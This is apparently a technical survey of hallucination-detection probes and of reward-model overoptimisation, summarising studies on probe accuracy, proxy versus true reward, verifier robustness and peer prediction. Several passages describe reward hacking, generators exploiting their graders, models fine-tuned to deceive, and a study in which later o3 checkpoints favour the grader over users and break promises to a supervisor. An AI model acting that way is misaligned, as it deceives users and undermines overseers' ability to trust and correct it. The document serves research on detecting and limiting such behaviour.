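| Test | Best uncertainty measure | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
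| Long answers, many subjects | 71.4% | 86.7% | 90.5% |
| Long medical answers | 64.7% | 87.3% | 90.6% |
| Trivia | 84.2% | 94.8% | 98.3% |
| Competition mathematics | 79.3% | 86.4% | 87.5% |

The probes transferred well to new subjects, medicine and mathematics, which were not in the training data. They transferred less well from short answers to long ones. Probes trained only on trivia were about 10 points worse on long answers than probes trained on long answers.

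The probe with adapters catches 72% of invented items at a cutoff that wrongly flags 10% of genuine ones. In a legal answer with 50 genuine names and citations and 10 invented ones, it would flag about 7 of the invented items and 5 of the genuine ones. This is useful to someone who will check the flagged items, but not accurate enough to remove them automatically. When Obeso and colleagues had the generator decline short factual questions that triggered the probe, meaningfully reducing false answers also eliminated about half of the correct ones.

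Some of the measured errors may be mistakes in the labels. In a test with errors planted in Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. The approach can also miss false claims about real things. If an answer says that a real judge decided a real case she never heard, there is no invented name to flag. However, the labels sometimes covered a whole phrase when no single item was at fault.

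### Probes as a training reward

Checking long answers by web search is too expensive to repeat at every step of reinforcement learning, but a probe that imitates the search-based checker costs very little. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, tried this at the company Goodfire with Gemma 3 12B as the generator and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the checker:

1. Two probes on Gemma's hidden states find the factual claims in a long answer and score each one for the chance that it is false.
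2. When a claim scores high, the software asks Gemma in a separate prompt to keep, retract or correct it.
3. Two further probes, which had learned from Gemini's verdicts, score the retraction or correction.
4. That score, multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance, is the reward.

The complete system, which also chose the best of 32 proposed corrections, reduced false claims by 58%. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 13 came from the corrections, and 35 came from inserting them while Gemma was still writing, which led it to make fewer false claims in the rest of the answer. Untrained Gemma with the same monitoring and inserted corrections reduced false claims by roughly 31%. Much of the benefit therefore comes from the probes' warnings and doesn't require reinforcement learning.

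The trained model still made about 63 claims per answer, as many as before, so its improvement didn't come from making fewer claims. The probes caught 56% of its false claims, and Gemma correctly fixed or retracted 58% of those, or about a third of all false claims. Gemini graded the results with much the same prompts that had produced the training labels, so the probes could have learned some of Gemini's errors without the test revealing it. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini with web search.

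If a reward probe reads the hidden states of the model being trained, the model can raise its reward by shifting those states in the direction w, without writing anything more accurate. Prasad and colleagues prevented this by running the probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the new text, so that only a change in the text could raise the reward. The trained model could still learn to write false text that the frozen copy represents as true. The researchers saw no sign of this in 360 steps, but said that further training might produce it.

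A probe can also label training data. In *Weak-to-Strong Honesty Alignment via Learning-to-Rank Supervision*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2025) trained a three-layer network on a model's hidden states to rank the model's candidate answers. A correct answer ranks highest, followed by an admission of ignorance when the model doesn't know, then a needless admission of ignorance, and finally a wrong answer given as fact. The network learned from 2,000 questions with known answers. It then helped choose answers to the remaining questions, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the chosen answers. They call the network a weak supervisor, although it depends on the hidden states of the model it supervises.

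### Does the detector need the generator's own hidden states?

Users of a text-only API can't attach a probe to the generator, but they can have an open model read the finished answer and attach a probe to that model. Comparing a probe on the generator with one on the open model, using the same answers, shows whether the generator's hidden states contain information that another model can't recover from the text.

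Piotrowski and colleagues ran this comparison on Phi-3.5-mini's mathematics answers, using the larger Llama 3.1 8B as the outside reader. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used a much simpler text reader, a classifier based on word frequencies. Both detectors had the question and the first 48 tokens of a response that had not yet stated an answer.

| Answers | Probe on the generator | Outside detector | Type of outside detector |
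| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School problems, Phi-3.5-mini | 83% | 83% | Probe on Llama 3.1 8B |
| Harder school problems, Phi-3.5-mini | 78% | 76% | Probe on Llama 3.1 8B |
| Competition problems, Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 91% | Probe on Llama 3.1 8B |
| First 48 tokens, looped model | 76% | 64% | Word frequencies |

Detectors that read the generator's own hidden states scored at most 2 AUROC points higher than detectors based on another language model, but 12 points higher than those based on word frequencies. The 12-point estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 3 to 21 points, because only 45 of the 412 responses were wrong. Other detectors that read the visible text did about as well as those that read the hidden states at predicting which questions the model would get wrong.

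When the facts are in a document, a model that didn't write the answer works well as a detector. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) had open models read documents, a question and another model's answer, and trained a linear probe to detect unsupported content. All the detectors below judged the same 2,700 answers from six models.

| Detector | Parameters of the model that reads the text | AUROC |
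| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, asked for a verdict | 3 billion | 66.1% |
| MiniCheck, a ready-made checker | 770 million | 66.3% |
| LettuceDetect, a text classifier | 396 million | 86.4% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 87.9% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 89.4% |
| 14-billion probe and LettuceDetect, averaged | – | 92.4% |

Probing Qwen's hidden states worked far better than prompting it for a verdict, but the probe was trained on 15,090 labelled answers and prompting used none. LettuceDetect, a conventional text classifier with an eighth of the parameters, was trained on the same answers and came within 1.5 points of the smaller probe. Most of the gap between the top and bottom of the table therefore seems to come from training on suitable examples. The probes also worked on generators left out of their training, losing no more than about 2 points. Rathmayr and colleagues didn't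 test probes on the generators' own hidden states, which were unavailable for the two closed models.

A separate model used to check another model's output can still be too small to detect errors well. In *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025), a probe on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 detected unsupported claims in news summaries with an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1, while a probe on the smallest GPT-2 scored 0.78. The F1 score accounts for both missed errors and false alarms.

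Recalling facts from memory is a harder test. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, gave each question to a generator and several other models, then trained a probe on each model's hidden states to predict whether the generator would answer correctly. The table shows the AUROC of the probe on the generator minus that of the best probe on another model, in percentage points. The "disagreement" columns cover only questions that exactly one of the two models answers correctly.

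| Generator | Trivia, all | Trivia, disagreement | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, disagreement | MATH, disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | +1.8 | +3.4 | +2.1 | +2.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | +1.8 | −1.2 | +2.0 | −1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.0 | +1.5 | −0.7 | +1.5 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | −1.0 | +2.2 | −0.6 | +1.5 | −0.9 |

HotpotQA is another set of factual questions. Over all questions, only Gemma's hidden states gave it an advantage. The row for Qwen3 32B is the most relevant to small guides, because outside models with 7 to 9 billion parameters predicted its factual errors slightly better than its own hidden states did. Xiao and colleagues likewise found that a model trained to predict its own correctness has no special advantage.

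This is partly because two models are both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a sign that one knows the answer usually holds for the other too. In the disagreement columns, where only one model is right, the generator's own hidden states are more informative than the outside model's on factual questions, but not on mathematics. This advantage is absent in the early layers and grows in the later ones, which is consistent with the model retrieving something from memory. However, the test somewhat favors the generator, because on these questions any sign that the outside model is right wrongly suggests that the generator is right too. Part of the gap may therefore come from misleading evidence in the outside model rather than better evidence in the generator.

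Ashuach and colleagues' probes read only the question, but a generator's hidden states become more informative after it has answered. Obeso and colleagues compared detectors on finished long answers. Probes trained with adapters on one model typically lost only 2 to 4 points when they judged another model's text. Probes on larger models did better on every generator's answers, and all the probes did worse on answers from larger generators. This is likely because a large model's answers include true facts that a smaller model hasn't learned, which a probe on the smaller model can't distinguish from fabrications. The smallest model they tested had 7 billion parameters, so a guide with a few hundred million could lose much more.

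### Recall is not the same as truth

Hidden states may show whether the generator is recalling something, but not whether what it recalls is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Barack Obama, whom a model's training text often mentions together with Chicago. That association can produce the true statement that he studied in Chicago or the false one that he was born there.

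Cheang and colleagues separated such errors from plain guesses by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measuring how much the next-token probabilities changed. They called a wrong answer *associated* if the change was larger than the average for right answers, and *unassociated* otherwise. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. Existing detection methods had an AUROC of 86% to 93% on unassociated errors, but only 48% to 69% on associated ones.

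Some of this difficulty comes from the definition of associated errors, which are wrong answers that depend on the subject's name as much as right answers do. But when the researchers altered the hidden states directly, both at the name and at the end of the prompt, associated errors again behaved like right answers.

Associated errors are a minority overall but more common for well-known subjects. For the subjects with the most Wikipedia readers, they made up 14% of all answers and unassociated errors 34%, so nearly three in ten errors were the hard-to-detect kind. "The capital of Kazakhstan is Almaty" is probably one of them, because so much text links Almaty to Kazakhstan and to being its capital. Cheang and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to decline questions it had answered wrongly and keep its right answers. It learned to decline for 82% of unassociated errors but only 33% of associated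 ones.

Probes can also learn features of a dataset that have little to do with truth. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, detectors tuned on one collection of document-based answers did no better than chance on another. On a new benchmark, Rathmayr and colleagues' probes kept an AUROC of 84–94% on question answering but fell to 64–70% on summaries, even though their training data included summaries. Obeso and colleagues' probes transferred better, perhaps because their training answers covered many more subjects.

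A detector can reliably flag an error without providing a way to correct it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that probes could detect false statements, but steering the model along the same signal did not correct them. Dynamic Self-Verify Decoding avoids this problem by having the generator try again, which works only when one of the alternatives is better.

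## What happens when a large model is optimised against a small guide

A guide can score ordinary answers well and still fail once the generator has learned what raises the score. In an invented example, a generator answers 1,000 history questions. It gives an exact date in 500 of its answers, and 450 of those are right, compared with 250 of the other 500. A small guide that gives answers with dates a higher score has a respectable AUROC of 74%, even though it uses no knowledge of history. Developers then train the generator on the guide's score, and soon every answer contains a date, including many that the generator made up. The average score reaches its maximum, but the share of right answers is still 70%. The guide's AUROC has dropped to 50%, because it now gives every answer the same score.

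Researchers call the guide's score the *proxy reward* and the quality developers want the *true reward*. *Overoptimisation* means raising the proxy reward so far that the true reward falls. It can happen through training or through selection, as when the accuracy of OpenAI's early mathematics verifier fell when it selected from more than 400 samples. Most of the AUROC figures in earlier sections come from answers that had not been optimised for a high score, so they don't show how accurate a guide would remain under optimisation.

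### A small guide for GPT-3

The best-known success of a small guide is InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors ranked sets of four to nine answers to some 33,000 prompts, and a reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to predict their choices. The difference between its scores for two answers is the logarithm of the odds that a person would prefer the first, so an answer that scores 1 point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train versions of GPT-3 with up to 175 billion parameters to score highly on the reward model. It used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for all of them because this saved computation and training a 175-billion-parameter one could be unstable.

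The guide predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors it had learned from and 69.6% of those made by other contractors. The contractors agreed with one another at about the same rate, 72.6%. People preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, so a guide 29 times smaller than the generator was good enough to improve it greatly. OpenAI also applied a KL penalty at each token to limit overoptimisation, so the result doesn't show how much further it could have optimised the generator against the guide before the answers got worse.

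### The rise and fall of the true reward

Finding that point takes a great many judgements of the true reward, and human judgements are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got around this by letting a model stand in for the people:

1. InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model became the "gold" model, whose score counted as the true reward.
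2. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher.
3. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels.
4. The researchers optimised a generator against each small model, by best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and tracked both scores.

They measured how far the generator had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the original. For best-of-N, no experiment is needed to find the divergence:

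KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

The gain in true reward followed a simple law for each method:

best-of-N: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets how quickly the true reward rises, and β sets how strongly the guide's mistakes pull it back down. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N law using samples of up to 1,000 answers, then found that it still fit samples of up to 60,000.

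With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain is highest at d = α/(2β) = 2. This is a KL divergence of 4, which best-of-N reaches at about N = 147. The last column shows a better guide with half the β.

| Answers to choose from | d | Gain, β = 0.25 | Gain, β = 0.125 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 | 1.13 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 1.69 |
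| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.91 |

Halving β doubles the peak gain from 1 to 2, because the peak is α²/4β. The new peak is at d = 4, which would take about 24 million samples to reach, so in practice the better guide's gain keeps rising slowly and is still rising at 60,000 samples. The poorer guide's curve is quite flat near its peak. Its gain at 16 samples is already 90% of its maximum, so stopping early gives up little of the gain.

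Reinforcement learning moved the generator much further from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-N did for the same improvement. This is partly because training can change a model in ways that affect neither the proxy reward nor the true reward. A KL divergence that is a useful warning sign for one method therefore can't be applied to the other. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy reward, the curves looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher true reward.

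Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to answers unlike those the guide learned from, because random noise in the guide's scores would not explain it. Selecting high scores would partly select lucky noise, but if the noise were normally distributed and varied as much as the true reward, the true reward would still rise, by half as much as the score. Unfamiliar answers can make it fall. For example, a guide might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and go on rewarding length long after it has stopped helping.

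### Bigger guides and bigger generators

With larger guides, the true reward was higher and peaked later. In reinforcement learning, α was about the same for guides of every size, while β fell as guide size increased. A small guide therefore steered the generator in roughly the right direction at first but became misleading sooner than a large one. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons as training data, guides of all sizes barely beat chance. Above that, larger guides generally improved faster.

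Gao and colleagues optimised generators of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against a guide with only 12 million. The larger generator, 500 times the guide's size, gained less, having started from better answers, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one's. The gap between proxy and true reward was also nearly identical. This is more surprising, since a stronger generator might be expected to find a guide's mistakes faster.

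*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that this comparison covers two generators. It also cites evidence in both directions. When trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one. In other work, however, more capable agents often exploited a badly specified reward, reaching a higher proxy reward but a lower true one. It is therefore unwise to assume that a generator's size doesn't matter.

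A guide's accuracy on ordinary text can also be a poor indication of how well it works in training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to choose the better of two stories. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes supplied the true reward. Judges that wrote out their reasoning were more accurate on a fixed set of human stories than judges that answered immediately. But when both kinds were used to train story generators, the judges that answered immediately usually gave better results, with a higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons.

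When the judge and generator both had 4 billion parameters, the generator's rating peaked at 961 with the judge that answered immediately. With the reasoning judge, it peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. By the same point, a generator guided by an untrained reasoning judge was rated 542, even though that judge was far less accurate on human stories. Some partly trained reasoning judges also guided the generator better than the fully trained, more accurate versions.

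I'd be cautious about blaming the reasoning itself.

The researchers also trained the two kinds of judge differently, and the 32-billion-parameter reference model answers at once, which may favour judges that do the same. A small follow-up with a different reference was inconclusive. The effect of size is clearer, at least for judges that answer at once. Larger ones kept improving the 4-billion-parameter generator even when they were bigger than the generator.

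### How much the training data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but couldn't find a clean law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(ln M, K)

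The reasoning assumes that optimisation works like picking the best of n random answers whose quality follows a bell curve. The best answer then beats the average by an amount that grows roughly as √(ln n). A KL budget of K allows a choice among about e^K answers, while M comparisons give the guide information about at most 2M answers. The smaller of these two numbers limits the gain.

Peak gain therefore grows slowly with more data. Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 is a 500-fold increase, but it raises √(ln M) by only 40%, from 2.53 to 3.55. Aouad and colleagues tested this range with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and guides of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest guide, √(ln M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 57.1% for M. Because ln M accounted for 99.0%, the exact formula is less certain than the finding that growth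 is slow.

This mostly refines the earlier result. The new law keeps the early rise with √KL and adds a stopping rule, under which the KL budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The derivation assumes the guide has no information about answers outside its comparisons, but a pretrained guide can generalise to new ones, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the proof. The experiments covered best-of-N and a reweighting of existing answers that imitates reinforcement learning. Aouad and colleagues left human preferences and actual training of the generator to future work.

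### Generators that look for the guide's mistakes

Gao and colleagues warned that their laws might break down for models capable of deliberately manipulating a guide, though they thought their own models were not. In *Odds Law*, Aksu (2026) works out the worst case for a verifier that accepts or rejects answers. On ordinary answers, acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f, where t is the rate at which the verifier accepts right answers and f is the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. For the worst case, Aksu replaces f with f*, the highest acceptance rate that any generator of wrong answers could achieve.

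The earlier verifier accepted 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, a ratio of 3, which raised accuracy from 40% to 67%. If the generator learns to make its wrong answers pass 90% of the time too, the ratio drops to 1 and accuracy among accepted answers returns to 40%. On ordinary answers, requiring three such verifiers with independent errors to all accept would multiply the odds of a right answer by 27 and raise accuracy to 95%. But if the generator's wrong answers pass all three as often as its right ones do, accuracy stays at 40%.

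Aksu calls a verifier robust if t/f* stays above 1, and proves that stacking robust verifiers works even against a generator that searches for their mistakes. The proof mostly substitutes f* into the formula for the odds, so the hard part is finding a robust verifier. Software that checks formal proofs is robust because it accepts only valid steps, however the proof was produced, but learned reward models often aren't. The worst case is also a very strict standard, since one wrong answer that a guide always accepts is enough to make f* equal to 1. However, f* doesn't measure how likely training is to find that answer. For facts, training may find it quickly, because a guide that has wrongly learned that Almaty is the capital of Kazakhstan will reward that error straight away.

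*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether training makes generators pay attention to a grader's preferences. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. In the other set, the preferences were swapped. A model whose style matched the grader's supposed preference in both cases was following the grader rather than the users.

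Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more on average than earlier ones did, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so the later models weren't simply more responsive to the documents. In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task.

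| Share of promises broken | Early version | Late version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Documents say the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. On two of the four main coding tests, the increase was smaller and less certain. The grader was whatever automatic process scored the answers, which may not have been a small model. The result still matters for small guides because developers can replace a guide whose weaknesses a generator has learned, but a generator that tries to work out what any grader rewards may adapt to the replacement.

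### When a weaker expert resists deception better

The evidence so far suggests that the wider the gap in ability, the easier a guide is to fool. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, found the opposite with a different kind of score. Their method, *peer prediction*, never asks the small model whether an answer is good. It works like this:

1. Several models, the participants, answer the same question.
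2. A small model, the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer.
3. The expert reads another participant's answer and makes the estimate again.
4. The participant whose answer it read earns the change in the logarithm of that probability.

Suppose the expert first gives an answer a probability of 10%. After reading an honest answer from another participant, it raises the probability to 40%, which earns that participant ln(40/10), or 1.39. A misleading answer that lowered the probability to 5% would earn −0.69. Every participant takes each role in turn. Honest, informative answers should help to predict one another because they are clues to the same facts.

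Qiu and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, no participant can expect to gain by being the only one to deceive, which makes honesty an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium rewards participants more. The main assumption is that participants and experts have the same beliefs about how answers relate to one another. A second theorem does not need this assumption if there are enough participants and experts, with varied beliefs drawn from the same population. Both theorems consider only a participant that deceives alone, so they do not rule out deception by a group.

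In the main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores from a 135-million-parameter expert, about 60 times smaller than the Llama model. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of an ordinary 7-billion-parameter judge. In separate tests without training, ordinary judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was over 100 times.

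The explanation compares the expert to a juror. A capable juror can work out most of the answer alone, so a witness changes little. A weak juror has to rely on the witness, so honest testimony helps a lot and false testimony does a lot of damage. The difference between the scores for honest and false testimony is therefore larger with a weak juror, which makes the deception easier to detect.

The pattern is uneven, however. When one copy of Qwen2.5 7B answered honestly and another deceptively, the honest copy scored higher on 80% of questions with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, 44% with a 3-billion one and 74% with a 7-billion one. Detecting deception also isn't the same as detecting errors. In a test of whether scores tracked correct answers, the best expert's correlation was 0.19, and an ordinary 7-billion-parameter judge reached 0.24. (Correlations between a graded score and a yes-or-no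 outcome tend to be low.)

Peer prediction is least reliable in the cases that matter most for this report. Averaged by subject, its scores correlated with accuracy at 0.80 in mathematics but −0.56 in general knowledge. The scored answers included several hundred words of reasoning, and shared reasoning helps the expert predict other answers much more than an isolated fact does. If most participants wrongly name Almaty as Kazakhstan's capital, "Almaty" may well predict their answers better than "Astana" does. Deliberate deception causes a similar problem. When at least two of the four participants were deceptive, a 7-billion-parameter expert rewarded the deceivers, though a 360-million-parameter one mostly didn't.

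The training experiment also tested the expert under fairly weak optimisation. Qiu and colleagues scored a fixed set of answers and trained the model on those, so it could not try new answers against the expert and learn which ones exploited it. The results are good evidence that a small model can expose some kinds of deception by a much larger one, but weaker evidence about whether the small model would withstand a long run of reinforcement learning.

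### Comparing the remedies

The easiest remedy is to optimise less, by drawing fewer samples, stopping training early or penalising KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked much like stopping early. At a given divergence, it raised the proxy reward but not the true reward, although they warned that this might depend on the training settings. Choosing when to stop requires knowing roughly where the true reward peaks, which takes either some measurements of the true reward or a rule such as the one from Aouad and colleagues. Optimising less also doesn't correct the guide's mistakes.

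Retraining the guide on the generator's latest answers deals with those mistakes more directly, because answers that were unfamiliar become part of its training data. If developers split the same total distance d into k equal stages and retrain the guide between them, the law of Gao and colleagues predicts an extra gain of

β · d · ln k

If β · d is 1, for example, the first retraining adds 0.69, the second 0.41 and the third 0.29. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports diminishing benefits, but Gao and colleagues derived this from their formula and didn't test it. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same throughout. Retraining also requires new judgements of the true reward, which are hard to get when no available supervisor can judge the new answers.

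Another option is to combine several guides, for instance by using the lowest of their scores, so that an answer has to satisfy all of them. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which such ensembles reduced overoptimisation, including a paper whose title says that they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Shared errors are the limit here. Aksu shows that if the errors of n voters have a correlation of γ, their combined vote is only as steady as that of

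n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent voters. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand guides are worth about ten. Optimisation probably makes matters worse, because it steers the generator towards the very answers on which all the guides are wrong.

Developers can also choose a guide that gives the generator less to exploit. A test program or proof checker is best where one exists. For facts, the nearest equivalent is a small model that checks each claim against a document the generator can't alter. The generator might still learn to exploit the small model's reading mistakes, but it would gain nothing from gaps in the small model's knowledge.
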